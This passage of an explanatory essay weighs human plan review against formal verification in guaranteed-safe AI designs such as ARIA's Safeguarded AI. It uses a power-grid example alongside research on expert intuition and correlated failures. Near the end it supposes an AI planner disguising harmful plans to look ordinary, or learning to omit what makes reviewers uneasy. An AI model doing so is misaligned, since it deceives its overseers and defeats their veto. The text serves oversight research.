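# What is lost when people stop reviewing individual AI plans and review world models and safety specifications instead

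## The informal veto and the designs that remove it

A common safeguard on automated systems is to have a person read the system's proposed plan, with the power to stop it. Some AI safety researchers want people to review a mathematical model of the world and a formal list of acceptable effects instead. Software would then prove that the AI's plans comply with the list. The proof can cover far more cases than a person could read. But a person can object to a plan that breaks no written rule, and these designs may not have anyone read the plans.

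Suppose an AI issues 10,000 plans a year for a regional electricity grid, or about 27 a day. Before a plan takes effect, software proves that the grid's frequency stays in bounds, that unserved energy (electricity that customers wanted and did not get) stays under a limit, and that the modelled risk of injury is under one in a million. One plan passes all three checks even though it cuts power to the same street every evening. The street is short, so the total of unserved energy hardly changes. People who live there depend on home ventilators to breathe, but the model has no variable for ventilators, so the cuts don't raise the modelled risk of injury above its limit. A person who reads the plan objects because the same street going dark every evening looks wrong.

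This case illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. A *plan* is a specific course of action, with its steps and expected effects, proposed before anyone carries it out. The *world model* is the mathematical description of how actions change the environment, here the equations that link switching decisions to frequency, supply and injuries. The *safety specification* is the formal statement of which effects are acceptable. It can use only the variables of the world model, and in the grid case it consists of three conditions, or *constraints*. The *verifier* is the software that proves that a plan meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability of failure. The *informal veto* is the reader's power to stop a plan because it looks wrong, without citing a written rule. The *specification gap* is the set of plans that pass the specification but that informed people would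 reject, and it includes the plan for the street.

The verifier's proof is valid, and a faster computer or a longer proof would give the same result. To catch the problem, somebody has to add the missing variable to the model or read the plan.

### How a proof takes the reader's place

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of designs a common name. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a world model, a specification and a verifier produce together. The definition requires the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. The verifier has to give a quantitative guarantee (a proof, a bound on a probability or something comparable) that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model should cover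 all potential future effects relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible.

For the grid, the work would go roughly like this. Engineers build the world model, probably with a good deal of help from AI. The model has to predict the effects of the AI's possible actions, in enough detail for the specification to be applied. A limit on unserved energy, for example, requires a model that tracks how much energy customers receive. Power systems experts audit the result. The people responsible for the grid, and ideally the people it serves, agree on the constraints, and specialists write these in the model's variables. The AI proposes a plan only after these steps are complete. The verifier then searches for a proof that, according to the model, the plan meets the specification. If it finds one, the plan goes ahead, and a monitor compares incoming measurements with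 the model's assumptions while the plan runs.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, so the design can use an opaque, untrusted AI to find the proof and a short program to check it. Dalrymple and colleagues say such a checker would take a few hundred lines of human-written code, and they conclude that people need not understand the AI system, or even the proof, so long as they understand the checker. People do have to understand the model and the specification, because no proof can establish that those are right.

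The paper gives fairly little weight to people who read plans. It contrasts its approach with "informal arguments based on qualitative or pre-theoretic intuitions", which fairly describes the objection to the street plan. It also ranks ways of specifying safety from 0 to 7, according to how much safety each would give if it worked. Level 0 is no specification, and Level 1 is a pool of human judges who go by their intuitions and preferences. Level 5 is specifications that AI assembles from parts that people have audited individually. But the scale compares approaches that would each be used alone, so it does not settle how much a human reader would add by checking plans after the verifier has passed them.

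A defender of guaranteed safe AI can correctly reply that the grid's operators in the street case never had a guaranteed safe system. The specification covers injury, and ventilators bear on injury, so a world model without them fails the third criterion. This gives the operators little help on the day, because the verifier reasons from the model and cannot report a variable that the model lacks. A more cautious model would help more. If it had counted every long outage as a possible injury, it would have stopped the plan without anybody having thought about ventilators. It would also stop many harmless plans, so somebody would have to decide how much caution was practical for the grid.

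The paper does allow for error in the model, and a footnote gives a simple case. Suppose that a specification covers *n* steps and that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a policy provably satisfies the specification in the model, then the probability that it does so in the real world is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With 24 hourly steps and an ε of one in ten thousand, which would be very good for a model, the formula gives about 0.9976. That leaves a chance of up to 2,400 in a million that the model fails at some point during the day, and if it does, the proof that injury risk is below one in a million no longer holds. So the uncertainty about the model can easily be much larger than the risk the verifier computed. It is also hard to estimate ε when the model is wrong because it omits something nobody thought to include.

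Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This seems right, since an auditor can go through a written list of variables and ask what is missing. But that is a different task from looking at a plan for one street, and people may not be equally good at both.

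### Two kinds of open agency

Other designs let people read the plan. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* starts from the usual picture of dangerous AI, a single agent that both plans and acts, and whose plans stay internal, perhaps uninterpretable and "in effect secret". Drexler proposes dividing the work among several systems. Generative models (systems that, like today's chatbots, produce varied outputs on request) write competing plans, and other models critique the plans and help compare them. Separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small increments, with schedules and budgets, while independent monitoring guides revisions. Drexler has large tasks in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and accepts a single agent for driving a car.

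Because one system writes the plan and another carries it out, the plan has to pass between them in a form the second system can use. That form exists outside both systems, so a person can open it. In the grid case, the evening's cuts would be written in a document before any switch moved. Drexler says the plan must be interpretable to the components downstream, and that people may be able to read it too, "with caveats". He adds that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. That comes close to an informal veto, because a plan that violates no constraint can still be rejected if whoever judges it cannot make sense of it.

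Drexler's design keeps plans available for review, but leaves open whether a human reviews them. A commenter under his post pointed out that the arrows in his diagram reach evaluation and implementation without going through the humans, and that an AI model could evaluate the plans against people's preferences. The commenter added that the instructions for surgery by nanomachines might run to terabytes, which people could not check at all. A control room could plausibly review 27 grid plans a day, but not 27,000.

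In December 2022 David Dalrymple, the first-named author of the guaranteed-safe paper, published a different architecture under his online name, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It also divides the work, but differently. One part learns a world model from scientific data and elicits stakeholders' wishes, a second plans against that model and those wishes, and a third acts in real time. People are involved mostly in the first part. AI services draft the world model and human experts review the drafts, which Dalrymple likens to programmers reviewing each other's code. Other services help stakeholders express their wishes in the model's formal language, and some of these deliberately generate scenarios that people would probably disapprove of. Dalrymple prefers formal properties to direct human judgement of outcomes because he considers such judgement "buggy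 and inconsistent".

The next steps are automated. A training process searches for controllers that perform well according to the formal preferences, and a simulator with formal guarantees tests each candidate for ways it could fail. A "bargaining solver" then calculates each candidate's value to each stakeholder and selects a compromise in which no stakeholder could do better without another doing worse.

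The output is a *policy*, a rule or trained controller that picks actions as situations arise, so no complete plan exists beforehand. Unlike a plan for Tuesday evening, which lists what will happen then, a policy for the grid contains a response to every evening that might occur. If it is a neural network, its text is a mass of numbers. To see what a policy would do, someone has to run it in the world model. Each run yields one *trajectory*, a single course of events under the policy.

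There are too many trajectories to read, so a reader sees only a sample. If demand in each hour can be low, normal or high, and the policy responds to each, a single day has 3²⁴ possible trajectories, or about 282 billion. Suppose the policy cuts off the street only on cold, windless evenings, which occur in one trajectory in 200. Someone who reads 20 trajectories drawn at random will miss the pattern about nine times out of ten. A verifier can do much better, because a proof about the policy can cover all 282 billion trajectories at once. This is the best argument for the design, and it applies to every hazard that the model contains.

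Sampling has another weakness, which reading more trajectories would not fix. The top-level policy in davidad's architecture works at a high level of abstraction to keep the computation manageable, and it hands detailed tasks to other policies with short time horizons. A top-level trajectory might record a reduction of load in a district without showing the street, so the reader would have nothing to object to.

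### What people still judge

davidad's architecture still includes human judgement. Before deployment, stakeholders receive reports about the proposed policy and about where the world is heading without it. They then decide whether the policy is ready, by a weighted majority vote or another rule that such a majority prefers. A stakeholder who thinks something in the report looks wrong may vote against a policy that has passed every formal test, without having to cite a constraint.

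This human judgement is coarser than the informal veto, though. In the grid case, the stakeholders would vote once on a controller that then runs the grid for months or years, and they would never see its plans for individual evenings. They would also work from a condensed report. Under a majority vote, one worried person could object but couldn't stop the controller from being approved, and the residents of a single street would be a very small minority.

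A public research programme took up the same arrangement in more detail. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of speculative research, made Dalrymple a programme director, and in March 2024 he added a note to his earlier post saying that his programme thesis had largely superseded it. As director, Dalrymple (2024) proposed in *Safeguarded AI* to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that works out the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps that AI within agreed limits. If verification of the high-performance policy failed, a backup policy with stronger guarantees would take over. His first example of a possible early demonstration was balancing electricity grids.

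A sample specification in his thesis shows how the street would be missed. It limits the probability that the AI controller injures someone who would have stayed unharmed if the AI had done nothing. "Injured" is a property of the world model's state, and the modellers define it in the model's language. If the model has no ventilators, a resident whose ventilator stops is not "injured" in any trajectory, so the street adds nothing to the probability. Dalrymple recognised the general danger. He wrote that the models serve as the root of trust for the whole certificate, so teams of humans must audit them.

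He did not rely on that audit alone. The tasks he listed for the programme's user interface included reviewing "proven guarantees and sample trajectories", red-teaming, in which people try to make the system fail, and writing new specifications "in light of shortfalls". Separate work would develop ways for diverse groups of stakeholders to make go/no-go decisions about any new deployment. So a person using ARIA's imagined interface could still look at a simulated evening and say that it looked wrong. The order of the tasks suggests that this objection would lead to a better specification, but it is less clear that the objection alone would stop anything.

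### ARIA's change of course

The programme, for which ARIA set aside £59m, has since moved away from the gatekeeper. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped selecting a team for its machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. Every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities a dedicated team would have developed were going to arrive anyway, and that the agency would more likely than not have picked no team.

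ARIA next changed the applications strand. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency dropped a planned second call for projects on cyber-physical systems (physical processes under software control, such as power grids) and turned to cybersecurity. It had originally wanted to show that powerful AI could be offered to the public in a much safer form than a general-purpose chat service. By then, the agency thought events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser.

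In May 2026, Ammann restated the programme's aims in *Safeguarded AI*. The £18m once earmarked for machine learning went to open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become "less likely", and that the programme would concentrate instead on making society more resilient.

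The new thesis is more explicit than the old one about where human attention should go. Ammann argues that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people therefore need to audit carefully. Her list of tools includes software that reveals edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It no longer includes sample trajectories, although a well-chosen counterexample could serve much the same purpose. She hopes that AI will operate in fields that today require human oversight at every step, but she also asks how institutions can adopt this technology and still keep the channels through which people hold them to human interests. An operator's power to reject a plan is one such channel, and Ammann names contestability among the things to preserve.

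The programme's money is currently going mostly to cybersecurity. ARIA is backing eight projects in that area with £22m, and its *Safeguarded AI* funding page invites more teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, which a central red team will then attack. Grid balancing is still listed as a possible use, and the early projects on physical systems will continue to their scheduled end. But the programme closes at the end of 2027, and without the second call it looks unlikely to show verified grid plans to grid operators and find out which ones they would refuse.

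## How a person notices a hazard that no rule names

Someone who objects to a plan because it looks wrong has often noticed something they can't yet describe. Psychologists have studied this most closely in people who make high-stakes decisions quickly, such as fire commanders and intensive-care nurses.

### Recognition first, reasons later

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 firefighters, with an average of 23 years' experience, about fires they had commanded. Each described one difficult, non-routine incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back through each decision and asked what options the commander had seen and why they had chosen the one they did. The researchers had expected commanders to weigh two options against each other, but they found evidence of this in fewer than 12% of the 156 decisions.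 In more than 80%, the commander had recognised the situation as a familiar type and gone straight to the action that usually suits it.

In Klein and colleagues' model of *recognition-primed decision*, a person first matches the situation to remembered cases. The match gives the person expectations about what will happen, plausible goals, the cues that matter and typical actions (Tissington, 2004, *Command decisions*). The person may then imagine carrying out the typical action, and change or drop it if the imagined result is bad. If the situation does not fit the expectations, the person stops to reassess and looks for more information (ShadowBox Training, *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*).

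An operator reading a grid plan could go through the same steps. The operator recognises a plan for a cold evening when supply will fall short, and automatically expects brief cuts that move around the district. If the plan instead cuts power to the same street every evening, the operator feels uneasy before working out why. The operator may then imagine the third evening there and, from memories of how people live, think of a reason, such as spoiled food or somebody's medical equipment. If no reason comes to mind, the operator has only the unease to go on.

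This is an extrapolation from the fire study, and someone reading a plan has only a document to go on, without the direct view of the scene that a commander has. The study also relied on commanders' memories of past events. They rarely thought of themselves as choosing between options, so the researchers had to infer what the alternatives had been. The researchers did ask about deliberate comparison first, to avoid hearing only what they hoped to hear.

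There is better evidence that people can notice a hazard without being able to explain it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew, but when researchers interviewed them about particular babies, they eventually described a range of cues. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

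### When the unease deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, who studied how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein, who studied experts whose intuition works, compared their evidence and agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, even if nobody can state them. The expert must also have had enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

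Firefighting and nursing meet both conditions fairly well. Picking stocks fails the first, because share prices already reflect any public information that would predict them. Long-term political forecasting seems to fail it too, since experienced experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he infected them.

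Whether plan review meets the first condition depends on what the plans are about. A plan for tomorrow evening's electricity involves equipment and daily habits whose patterns an operator can learn. A plan to restructure a national economy over twenty years is closer to political forecasting. Even a grid operator, though, may have learned to spot bad plans by reviewing ones that people wrote. An AI may make different mistakes, and these may change whenever its developer updates it.

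The second condition is harder to meet. A reviewer who stops a plan doesn't learn whether it would have caused harm. If the reviewer lets a harmful plan through, the harm may appear months later in a hospital's records, where nobody connects it with the plan. Engineers could run the rejected plans in a simulator, but a simulator that uses the same world model also has no ventilators, so the result would suggest that the reviewer was wrong to object.

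A good verifier gives reviewers even less practice, because it removes plans with known faults before anyone reads them. Doctors face a similar problem. In the University of Oxford's *Doctors' gut feeling should not be ignored*, the clinical researcher Ann Van den Bruel points out that immunisation has made serious childhood infections rare, so doctors now have less experience of them.

A reviewer can learn what is normal without seeing a disaster, since ordinary plans arrive every day. This knowledge may matter more than experience of disasters. Van den Bruel and her co-authors cite research suggesting that a doctor's gut feeling depends mostly on knowing what is normal, and much less on knowing the dangerous illness. An experienced reviewer should therefore be fairly good at noticing that a plan is unusual, but there is less reason to trust the same reviewer's judgement that the unusual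 plan is dangerous.

### Children whose examination was reassuring

Medicine has a close parallel to a reader objecting after a formal check has passed. *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) used records of 3,890 children aged up to 16, recruited consecutively in 2004. All had come to family doctors or community paediatricians in Flanders, Belgium, with an illness of no more than five days.

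At the end of each consultation, before any further tests, the doctor recorded two judgements. One was a clinical impression, based on the history, observation and examination, of whether the illness was serious. The other was whether the doctor had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even without knowing why. The analysis counted "unsure" as a yes. A panel that did not know the doctors' judgements then identified 21 children with a serious infection, defined as a listed condition, such as pneumonia or meningitis, that kept the child in hospital for at least 24 hours.

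In 3,369 of the children, the doctor's clinical impression was that the illness was not serious. Six of them turned out to have a serious infection. Within this group, the doctors' gut feelings were distributed as follows:

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling that something was wrong | 2 | 44 |
| No gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 |

Doctors had a gut feeling about a third of the seriously ill children and about 1.3% of the others, so the feeling was about 25 times as common among the seriously ill (a likelihood ratio of 25.5). A child in this group had about one chance in 560 of being seriously ill, but one in 23 if the doctor had a gut feeling.

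In terms of plan review, the clinical impression is the verifier and the gut feeling is the reader's objection. Of the dangerous cases that passed the formal check, one in three drew an objection. This share is the *detection rate*. There were 22 false alarms for each case caught. In plan review, a false alarm that stops a good plan is a *false veto*. For a sick child, a false alarm might lead to a second opinion, so 22 of them seem acceptable. For the grid, it would depend on how much harm came from delaying a good plan.

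The estimates are very uncertain because they rest on six children. The 95% confidence interval is 7.9 to 82 for the likelihood ratio and 4% to 100% for the share of cases caught. That share would have been a half if the doctors had caught one more child, and a sixth if they had caught one fewer. The study also measured only what doctors could have achieved by acting on the feeling.

The strongest contextual factor was a parent's concern that this illness was different from earlier ones, which multiplied the odds of a gut feeling by about 36. The researchers had told doctors beforehand that an unusually anxious mother might give them such a feeling, which may have strengthened the link. Still, a parent can plausibly help because they know how the child behaves on other days. On the grid, the closest equivalent would be someone who knows the street.

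Later studies have been less encouraging. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections in England. Clinicians reported a gut feeling in 20% of cases. Those children were more likely to enter hospital within 30 days (1.8% against 0.7%), but the difference largely disappeared once the researchers adjusted for recorded signs such as wheezing. They also found no evidence of a link between hospital admission and a gut feeling that the clinician had despite rating the illness as mild, which is close to the Belgian definition. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, studied 162 feverish children in a hospital emergency department in Riga and found a likelihood ratio of only 3.1 for gut feeling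 (4.9 for certified paediatricians and 2.4 for trainees).

These studies differ in their patients and in what they counted as a bad outcome, so they don't refute the Belgian result, but they do suggest a reason why results vary. In Riga, 21 of the 23 seriously ill children who gave the doctor a gut feeling also had a recognised warning sign, such as drowsiness or shortness of breath, that a formal checklist could have included. Similarly, a reader's objection to a plan adds little if it concerns something the verifier already measures, and is most useful when it responds to something outside the world model.

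### What written rules leave over

Better rules would leave fewer cases that only a reader can catch, but there are old arguments that some will always remain. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that laws are general, and that about some matters no general statement is correct. The lawmaker writes what is true in most cases, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle attributes the error to the subject matter, not to the law or the lawmaker. His remedy is *equity*, which corrects the general rule to match what the lawmaker would have said about the case if present. He compares it to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone.

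The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart found a related difficulty in language. A rule that forbids vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He thought that rules have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, a feature he called *open texture*. According to Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, Hart regarded this as an advantage because it lets people interpret a rule reasonably in situations its writers did not foresee. Lon Fuller replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) that even the clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. His example was a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial.

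A formal safety specification leaves no such doubtful cases, because every plan either keeps unserved energy under the limit in the model or doesn't. But the modellers had to decide what would count as an injury before seeing the cases in which it would matter. Formalising a rule therefore removes the room for interpretation that Hart valued, but it doesn't solve Aristotle's problem, because a precise general statement can still be wrong about one street.

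A person who reads each plan and can veto it can supply some of the missing equity by objecting where the specification's authors would have. The authors can then amend the specification, but somebody has to notice the first case. The reader can only stop plans that the specification allows, whereas equity can also excuse an act that the letter of the law forbids, such as putting a truck in a park as a war memorial despite a ban on vehicles.

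### When the unease is wrong

People often reach different conclusions when given the same information on two occasions. Kahneman and Klein cite an experiment in which 29 clinicians used personality-test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements and then applied it to new patients. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because a formula treats the same scores the same way every time.

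In plan review, this kind of noise would mean that a plan's approval depended partly on who read it and when. *Physicians' appraisal of parental concerns* identifies fatigue as one influence on how doctors weigh what parents tell them, and fatigue presumably also affects how a grid operator judges a plan at the end of a night shift. Having several people read each plan independently would reduce the noise but take several times as much work.

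For hazards with known signs, a formula fitted to the reader's past objections could well do better than the reader. But Goldberg's formulas used test scores that somebody had already chosen to record. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for relying on an algorithm include confidence that its variables are adequate, and the street case fails that condition.

Readers cannot easily correct for this by trusting only their strongest feelings. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable guide to whether an intuition is right. A person can be confident because the available information is consistent, even when it is poor.

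Recognition also makes people suspicious of new plans. A plan can fail to match remembered cases because it is dangerous or because nobody has thought of it before, and the reviewer may feel much the same unease either way. This matters particularly for AI planners, since one reason to use them is that they may find plans people would not.

The best-known example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page puts the chance of its 37th move in the second game being played at 1 in 10,000. DeepMind's co-founder recalls in Hassabis (2026), *From games to biology and beyond*, that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. They might well have vetoed it if they could have, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for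 AlphaGo to win.

Reviewers would sometimes have been right to worry about strange moves, but they could not always have told when. After the fifth game, Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that an early AlphaGo move had looked like a mistake but might have been a creative new one. Go players can at least finish the game and study the result, but when reviewers veto a plan, nobody finds out how it would have ended.

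The commentators were judging whether the move would help AlphaGo win, and the program was better at judging that. As AI planners improve, people's sense of which plans will achieve their goals should carry less weight. But the operator can accept that the street plan balances supply and demand efficiently and still object to what it does to the people on that street. Go has no counterpart to those people, because its rules contain everything that matters to the result. Move 37 is therefore a good reason to distrust a reader's complaint that a plan won't work, but a weaker one to dismiss a reader's question about who will be hurt.

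### What shows in a plan and what does not

A reader can be expected to notice a hazard only when something in the plan conflicts with what the reader knows about ordinary life. For example, a plan may burden the same people again and again, which a reader can notice if the plan names the places it affects. It may take a drastic step for a trivial gain, such as disconnecting a hospital's backup supply to save a little fuel. It may also rely on something the reader knows is untrue, such as a repair crew being available at a depot that closed last year.

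Other hazards leave no such sign. A slightly wrong setting on a protective relay may look like any other number. Hundreds of plans may each overload a transformer a little until it wears out, though each plan describes an ordinary evening. Reading more carefully also won't reveal a danger that depends on a fact neither the reader nor the modellers know, such as a hidden crack in a pylon. Doctors likewise sensed nothing unusual in some of the Belgian children. One three-year-old with a kidney infection had a fever, signs of a cold and a stomach ache, and the doctor had no gut feeling that anything was wrong.

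The planner can also make a harmful plan look ordinary. Readers sense danger by contrast with normal plans, so an AI trying to get a harmful plan approved could make it resemble them. Even without intending to deceive, an AI trained on which plans people accept may learn to leave out whatever makes readers uneasy, whether or not that also removes the harm.

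## How much safety the veto adds to a verified plan

A reviewer who sometimes catches a bad plan will also block some good ones and spend time on every plan. Whether reviewing plans is worthwhile depends on six quantities.

### The value of reading every plan

Let *p* be the share of verified plans that fall in the specification gap, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-veto rate (the share of good plans that the reader stops). Let *L* be the loss from a bad plan, *B* the benefit of a good one and *c* the cost of a review. *L* and *B* are both relative to what happens if the reader stops the plan, which for the grid is a cautious fallback schedule.

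A verified plan is bad with probability *p*, and the reader then stops it with probability *d*, so reading it saves *p·d·L* on average. It is good with probability 1 − *p*, and the reader then stops it with probability *f*, which loses (1 − *p*)*·f·B* on average. The review costs *c* either way. Reading every plan therefore pays when

*p·d·L* > (1 − *p*)*·f·B* + *c*.

For the grid, suppose that *p* is 0.1%, *d* is 60% and *f* is 2%. Of the 10,000 verified plans a year, ten are bad. The reader stops six of them, so four go ahead instead of ten, a reduction by a factor of 2.5. To reduce the number by a factor of ten, the reader would have to catch nine of the ten. The reader also blocks about 200 of the 9,990 good plans.

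Suppose also that a review costs £30 of an engineer's time and that a good plan saves £2,000 compared with the fallback. Reviewing every plan then costs £300,000 a year in time and about £400,000 in lost savings. The reviews stop six bad plans, so they are worth the £700,000 if a bad plan costs more than about £117,000 on average. A plan likely to kill someone on a ventilator easily meets that condition, but one that spoils the contents of some freezers probably doesn't.

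The threshold rises quickly as the detection rate falls, because the costs stay the same:

| Detection rate | Bad plans stopped | Good plans blocked | Loss per bad plan at which reading pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 a year | 200 a year | £117,000 |
| 30% | 3 a year | 200 a year | £233,000 |
| 10% | 1 a year | 200 a year | £700,000 |
| 1% | 1 every ten years | 200 a year | £7 million |

A better specification has a similar effect. If it closes most of the gap and *p* falls to 0.01%, the reader stops six bad plans every ten years, and each plan stopped has to justify ten times as much reviewing.

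These values of *d* and *f* are invented, but they aren't wildly optimistic. If the reader were as accurate as the Belgian doctors' gut feelings, the veto would stop about three bad plans a year and block about 130 good ones. In either case most vetoes are mistakes. With the grid's numbers, only 6 of 206 are correct, even though the reader passes 98% of the good plans. Managers who see only the vetoes may well conclude that the reader is useless.

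False vetoes cost less if an objection leads to a second look instead of the fallback schedule. If each false veto cost £100 instead of £2,000, the threshold would drop from £117,000 to about £53,000.

Reviewers can also veto more good plans without catching more bad ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested AI overseers that accepted or rejected other systems' work. When the work came with a more detailed record of how it was done, the overseers rejected correct work 21 percentage points more often but caught planted errors about equally often. The evidence of each error was always visible to the overseers, so detection had little room to improve. If attaching long proof logs to grid plans had the same effect on a human reader, the reader would block about 2,300 good plans a year and still stop only six bad ones.

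The formula uses one average loss for all bad plans, which can be misleading. Suppose that nine of the ten bad plans would cost £20,000 each and the tenth would cost £5 million. A reader who catches only the nine detects 90% of the bad plans and saves £180,000, while a reader who catches only the tenth detects 10% and saves £5 million. It therefore makes sense to weight detection by the harm each plan would do.

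### Measuring detection on the right plans

The *d* in the formula is the detection rate among plans that have already passed the verifier. Researchers could easily measure a different rate by mistake.

Suppose that the AI also drafts 500 plans a year that break a written constraint, for example by overloading a power line. The verifier stops all of these. An engineer who read them would probably do well too, because engineers learn to look for overloaded lines. Say the engineer catches 475 of the 500, and six of the ten in the specification gap. In a trial that mixed all 510 bad drafts, the engineer's detection rate would be 94%. If the engineer caught only one of the ten, the rate would still be 93%. The overall rate is therefore almost useless for measuring what the engineer adds to the verifier.

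The error grows when somebody multiplies the two checks' miss rates. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard rule that if two redundant components fail independently, each at most once in *n* times, both fail together at most once in *n*² times. In the trial, the verifier misses 10 of 510 bad drafts and the engineer misses 29 of 510. Multiplying these rates predicts that about 0.6 bad plans a year will get past both, but four do. For the engineer who catches one of the verifier's ten misses, the prediction is 0.7 and the true number is nine.

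We can't multiply the two checks' miss rates, because both checks tend to miss the same plans. A flawed plan reaches the reviewer only if the people who wrote the specification didn't anticipate its flaw. A reviewer who shares their training and concerns will probably miss it too.

### Twenty-seven programs and the same mistakes

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when some hoped to make critical software reliable by having several people write the same program separately. A computer would run all the versions and take the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

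Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

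The programs were very reliable individually. Six of the 27 never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the million tests. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126 tests, given the programs' individual failure rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared mistakes were conceptual. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is false at the limited precision the program used. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Even the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others.

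Critics argued that more disciplined development would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led group had since reached the same conclusion with 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics recommended. They also reported that programs often failed on the same inputs because of different faults, since some inputs were hard and programmers made different mistakes on them. With a grid plan, the people writing the specification and the person reading the plan could likewise overlook the same danger for different reasons. The writers may leave out ventilators because they have no data on them, and the reader may miss the danger because the plan lists feeder numbers instead of homes.

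Still, the extra versions helped. Groups of three programs voting together failed at a rate of about 0.00004, compared with 0.0007 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups' rate would have been about 0.000001. A second check can therefore be well worth having even when it adds much less safety than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

Using different AI systems doesn't solve the problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by several companies' AI models in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, against about 115 expected. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but much of this reduction came from outvoting one program that failed more than 10,000 times. When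 two programs in a group shared the most common mistake, computing the wrong kind of circle, voting couldn't remove it, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

Engineers can safely multiply probabilities in one case, when one of two checks is so simple that it might be perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues analyse this case in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. The chance that both checks fail is at most the other check's failure rate times the probability that the simple one is imperfect. A short proof checker might qualify, but it checks only the proof. The case doesn't cover a tired person reading plans, who could not plausibly be perfect.

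The operators also can't easily establish independence by keeping records. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. The grid has a milder version of this problem. Even if someone eventually identified all ten bad plans in a year and found that the reader had stopped six, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

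Plan review has one advantage over the programming experiments, in which everybody did the same task. Reading a plan for Tuesday evening is a different task from writing a general specification, and the operators can choose a reviewer who knows things the specification's writers don't. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed earlier, more optimistic experiments on human oversight of AI and concluded that the results were probably good partly because people knew things the models didn't. They expect this advantage to shrink as models improve. For now, a district nurse might add more to the grid's verifier than a second power engineer would.

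### What happens to the things nobody listed

So far the ten bad plans could be random accidents. But an AI planner searches for the best plan it can find, and that search can make omissions in the planner's instructions much more harmful. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this effect in a simple model.

The model represents the world as a list of attributes and assumes that people are better off whenever any one of them increases. The attributes compete for a shared resource, so once it is fully used, more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum. People give the AI an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the AI keeps increasing the objective's value as far as the shared resource allows.

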